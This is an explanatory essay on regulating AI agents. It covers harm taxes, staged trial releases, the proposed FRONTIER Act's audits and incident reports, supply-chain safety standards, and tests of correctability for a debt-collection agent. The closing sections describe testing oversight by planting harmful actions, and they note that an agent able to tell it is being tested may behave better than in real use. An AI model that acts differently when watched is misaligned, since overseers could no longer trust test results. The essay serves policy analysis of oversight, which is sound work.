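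The usual economic remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to that harm. A regulator can charge the tax after the harm occurs, which works like strict liability, or in advance, based on the expected harm.

Suppose an agent is worth $10 to each of 10,000 businesses, and each would pay that much for it. The regulator thinks the agent is equally likely to do $2 or $30 of harm to outsiders per customer. The average is $16, so releasing it to everyone would cost society an average of $6 per customer. But if the harm turns out to be $2, society would gain $8 per customer from release, which makes a trial attractive.

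A developer that shared the regulator's beliefs, and could pay, would make the right choice under either tax. Charging after the harm goes wrong in two cases:

- **The developer is too optimistic.** If it sees only a 10% chance that the agent is the dangerous kind, it expects to pay $4.80 per customer. It releases the agent to everyone immediately.
- **The developer has limited liability.** If it can never pay more than its $10 of revenue per customer, it expects to pay $6, even with accurate beliefs. It again releases the agent to everyone.

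An advance charge of $16 prevents the hasty release in both cases, but it can lead to a trial of the wrong size. In the model, a trial with µ users reveals the truth with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes the result certain and α measures how quickly the chance rises with µ. The best trial size is

µ = κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. *N* is the number of potential customers. Λ is the gain per customer that the developer or regulator expects from a later release, divided by the net cost of each trial customer, when the trial and the later period count equally.

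With α at 0.5 and κ at 10,000, only a full release is certain to reveal the truth. The regulator sees a 50% chance of a later gain of $8, so its Λ is 4/6 and its best trial has 1,111 customers. The optimistic developer sees a 90% chance, so its Λ is 7.2/6 and it enrols 3,600. By the regulator's estimate, the larger trial reduces society's expected gain from about $6,700 to $2,400. If the advance charge can't exceed the developer's revenue, an extra trial customer costs the developer nothing, so it has no financial reason to keep the trial small.

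The regulator could adjust the tax to correct for a developer's optimism if it knew how optimistic the developer was. But optimists would owe more than pessimists, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. A single rate for all developers can be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator control release directly, in two stages. First, the regulator either permits full release or limits the trial, in this example to 1,111 customers. After seeing the results, it either approves the agent for everyone or orders its withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the social optimum even when developers have limited liability. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will always use its full allowance.

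Guerreiro and colleagues note that financial regulators already work this way. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea.

The result depends on developers being at least as optimistic as society. A developer that fears a scandal, or captures little of an agent's benefit, may run too small a trial or never release a useful agent, and a permit does not require it to go ahead. The "social optimum" also reflects the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer's optimism is justified, the regulator will delay or block agents that would make people better off.

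Letting the developer choose the design weakens the result further. In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer decide how novel, and therefore how risky, its system will be. Suppose a design with strong controls would give society a net gain of 10, while a riskier design would give it only 4 but earn the developer more. The regulator would like to announce that it will reject the riskier design. But once the developer has built it, rejection gives society nothing and approval gives it 4, so the regulator approves. A developer that expects this builds the riskier design. Testing and approval still screen out systems that do more harm than good, but they no longer guarantee that the developer builds the best one for society.

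Limiting the number of customers limits harm only if harm grows with the number of users, which is an assumption of the model. The Hugging Face break-in happened before the AI model responsible had any customers. A trial of an agent with internet access would need to limit what the agent can reach, as well as who can use it. Withdrawal is possible only while the developer controls the AI model, so the second stage is of little use once the weights are public.

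### Audits and incident reports

Outside auditors can check a developer repeatedly, which suits agents that change every few weeks. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would require such checks of the largest American developers. Its duties increase with a company's size, and its financial thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
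|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Pay a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

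The table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. A verifier, by contrast, has to decide whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes.

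The verifier's test comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test counts benefits the developer can't charge for, which should protect useful models from excessive control. But it doesn't check whether an additional safeguard would be worth its cost. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $90 billion would pass without a $5 billion safeguard that could cut that loss to $20 billion, even though the social optimum would include it.

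Letting developers choose and pay their verifiers could favour lenient ones. But a verifier could lose its licence for missing inadequate safeguards in a model it assessed, and it would gain nothing from the model's useful work, so it might instead be too strict. The bill tries to limit leniency with rules on conflicts of interest, but it has no similar protection against excessive caution.

Incident reporting is easier for the regulator because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance what will go wrong. Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe one had happened. Loss of control of a model counts, including during internal use, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". If the Medicare breach qualified, OpenAI would have had three days to report it instead of the 30 it took to tell the Australian government.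 However, the report would have gone to an official in the US Commerce Department, and the bill's summary mentions no duty to tell the victim.

A reporting deadline also doesn't help with incidents that a developer never detects, so regulation would have to require developers to keep and review logs as well.

The bill does not cover ordinary harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A million false credit reports that cost their victims $2,000 each would do $2 billion of harm but would not meet this definition, because the losses would be spread over many incidents and would mostly not be property damage.

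The bill has not become law. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The original text would stop states from setting their own requirements for frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan outlined a revision on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text was still not public ten days later.

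California and New York already require safety disclosures and incident reports from the largest developers, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. Their knowledge may have made the rules more practical, but companies that help write a rule can also keep it from requiring much beyond what they already do.

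### Which company has to comply

A rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer and colleagues model a supply chain in which a specialist, such as a start-up making a debt-collection agent, builds on a general developer's model. In their analysis, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than having no standard, because the general developer leaves the safety work to the specialist.

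The table applies stronger rules to the earlier example, in which each company earns 2 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the amount it adds.

| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist must reach 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
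| General developer must add 2, specialist must reach 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, any standard for the specialist between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. A standard below 1.5 changes nothing, because the general developer still does better by adding its share. A standard above 2 makes the product safer, but the specialist makes no profit.

In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company's safety work benefits the other, so both do too little when they decide separately, and the law requires both to do more. Laufer and colleagues likewise find that well-chosen standards for both companies can benefit everyone the rules cover. To choose such standards, the regulator has to know what each company can reasonably contribute, which is hard when the companies themselves may disagree about it.

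This is a reason to worry about oversight duties that fall only on whoever sells the finished agent. A start-up can add approval prompts but can't retrain the underlying model, so its supplier may leave the start-up to compensate for a poor trained disposition. In Europe the supplier would still have some duties, because the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and Interface expects those rules to cover agents at least in part. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite gap. It regulates companies that train the largest models but not a start-up that only builds on them, even though the start-up decides whether anyone checks a debtor's date of birth.

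### Who receives the control

A law that requires more control without specifying who holds it lets the developer keep that control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act avoids this by giving control to the people who supervise the system, usually the deployer's staff. They can protect the deployer but may have little reason to protect anyone else.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the Secretary of Commerce new power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could misuse that power to punish a company or favour its rival. The bill therefore requires written reasons and lets the developer challenge an order in court. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These limits would make a bad order harder to keep in force, though they would not prevent one.

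For people like Ms Lopez, a more useful rule would require the agent's operator to notify a debtor and wait a few days before reporting the debt. She would then control one decision that affects her, without gaining power over the rest of the practice's work. The regulator would have to identify which decisions require a delay, because delaying every reminder would make the agent useless.

### A standard for harm stopped

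A performance standard requires a result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For agents, that result would be effective correctability. The table compares three invented versions of the debt-collection agent, using the illustrative model's potential harm of 20 to users and 40 to third parties.

| Version | Prompts per day | Harm to users prevented | Harm to third parties prevented | Oversight cost | Gain to customers | Gain to society |
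|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | 40 | 8 | 4 | 15 | −7 | −3 |
| Automated check | 2 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Automated check, plus identity check before credit reports | 3 | 18 | 32 | 16 | 2 | 34 |

A regulator that counted prompts would favour the first version, even though that version is worse than having no checks. Customers would choose the second. Only a test that measures harm to outsiders separately would show why the third is best for society.

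To run such a test, an inspector could plant harmful actions in an agent's ordinary work and record how many of them the checks stopped in time or fully reversed. Severe actions should count for more than minor ones. If the product relies on human approval, the people in the test should be typical users several hours into a normal day's work, since attention fades. The inspector should also record the time users spent and the useful actions the checks blocked, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score with an agent that does almost nothing.

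The number of trials an inspector needs depends on the claim being tested. If a product stops about 90% of planted actions, the inspector needs roughly 860 trials to estimate the rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 catastrophic actions get through, the inspector needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. The inspector would have to keep the test cases secret and replace them often, or developers would train their agents and classifiers to recognise them. An agent that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than it does in real use.

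A trial release lets the regulator check the results against real use. During a trial of the debt-collection agent, the regulator could ask a random sample of the people the agent had reported to credit bureaus whether they owed the money. If 6 out of 300 did not, the error rate would be about 2%, and the regulator could compare the harm from those mistakes with the cost of an identity check. Neither the developer nor the dental practice has much reason to ask them.
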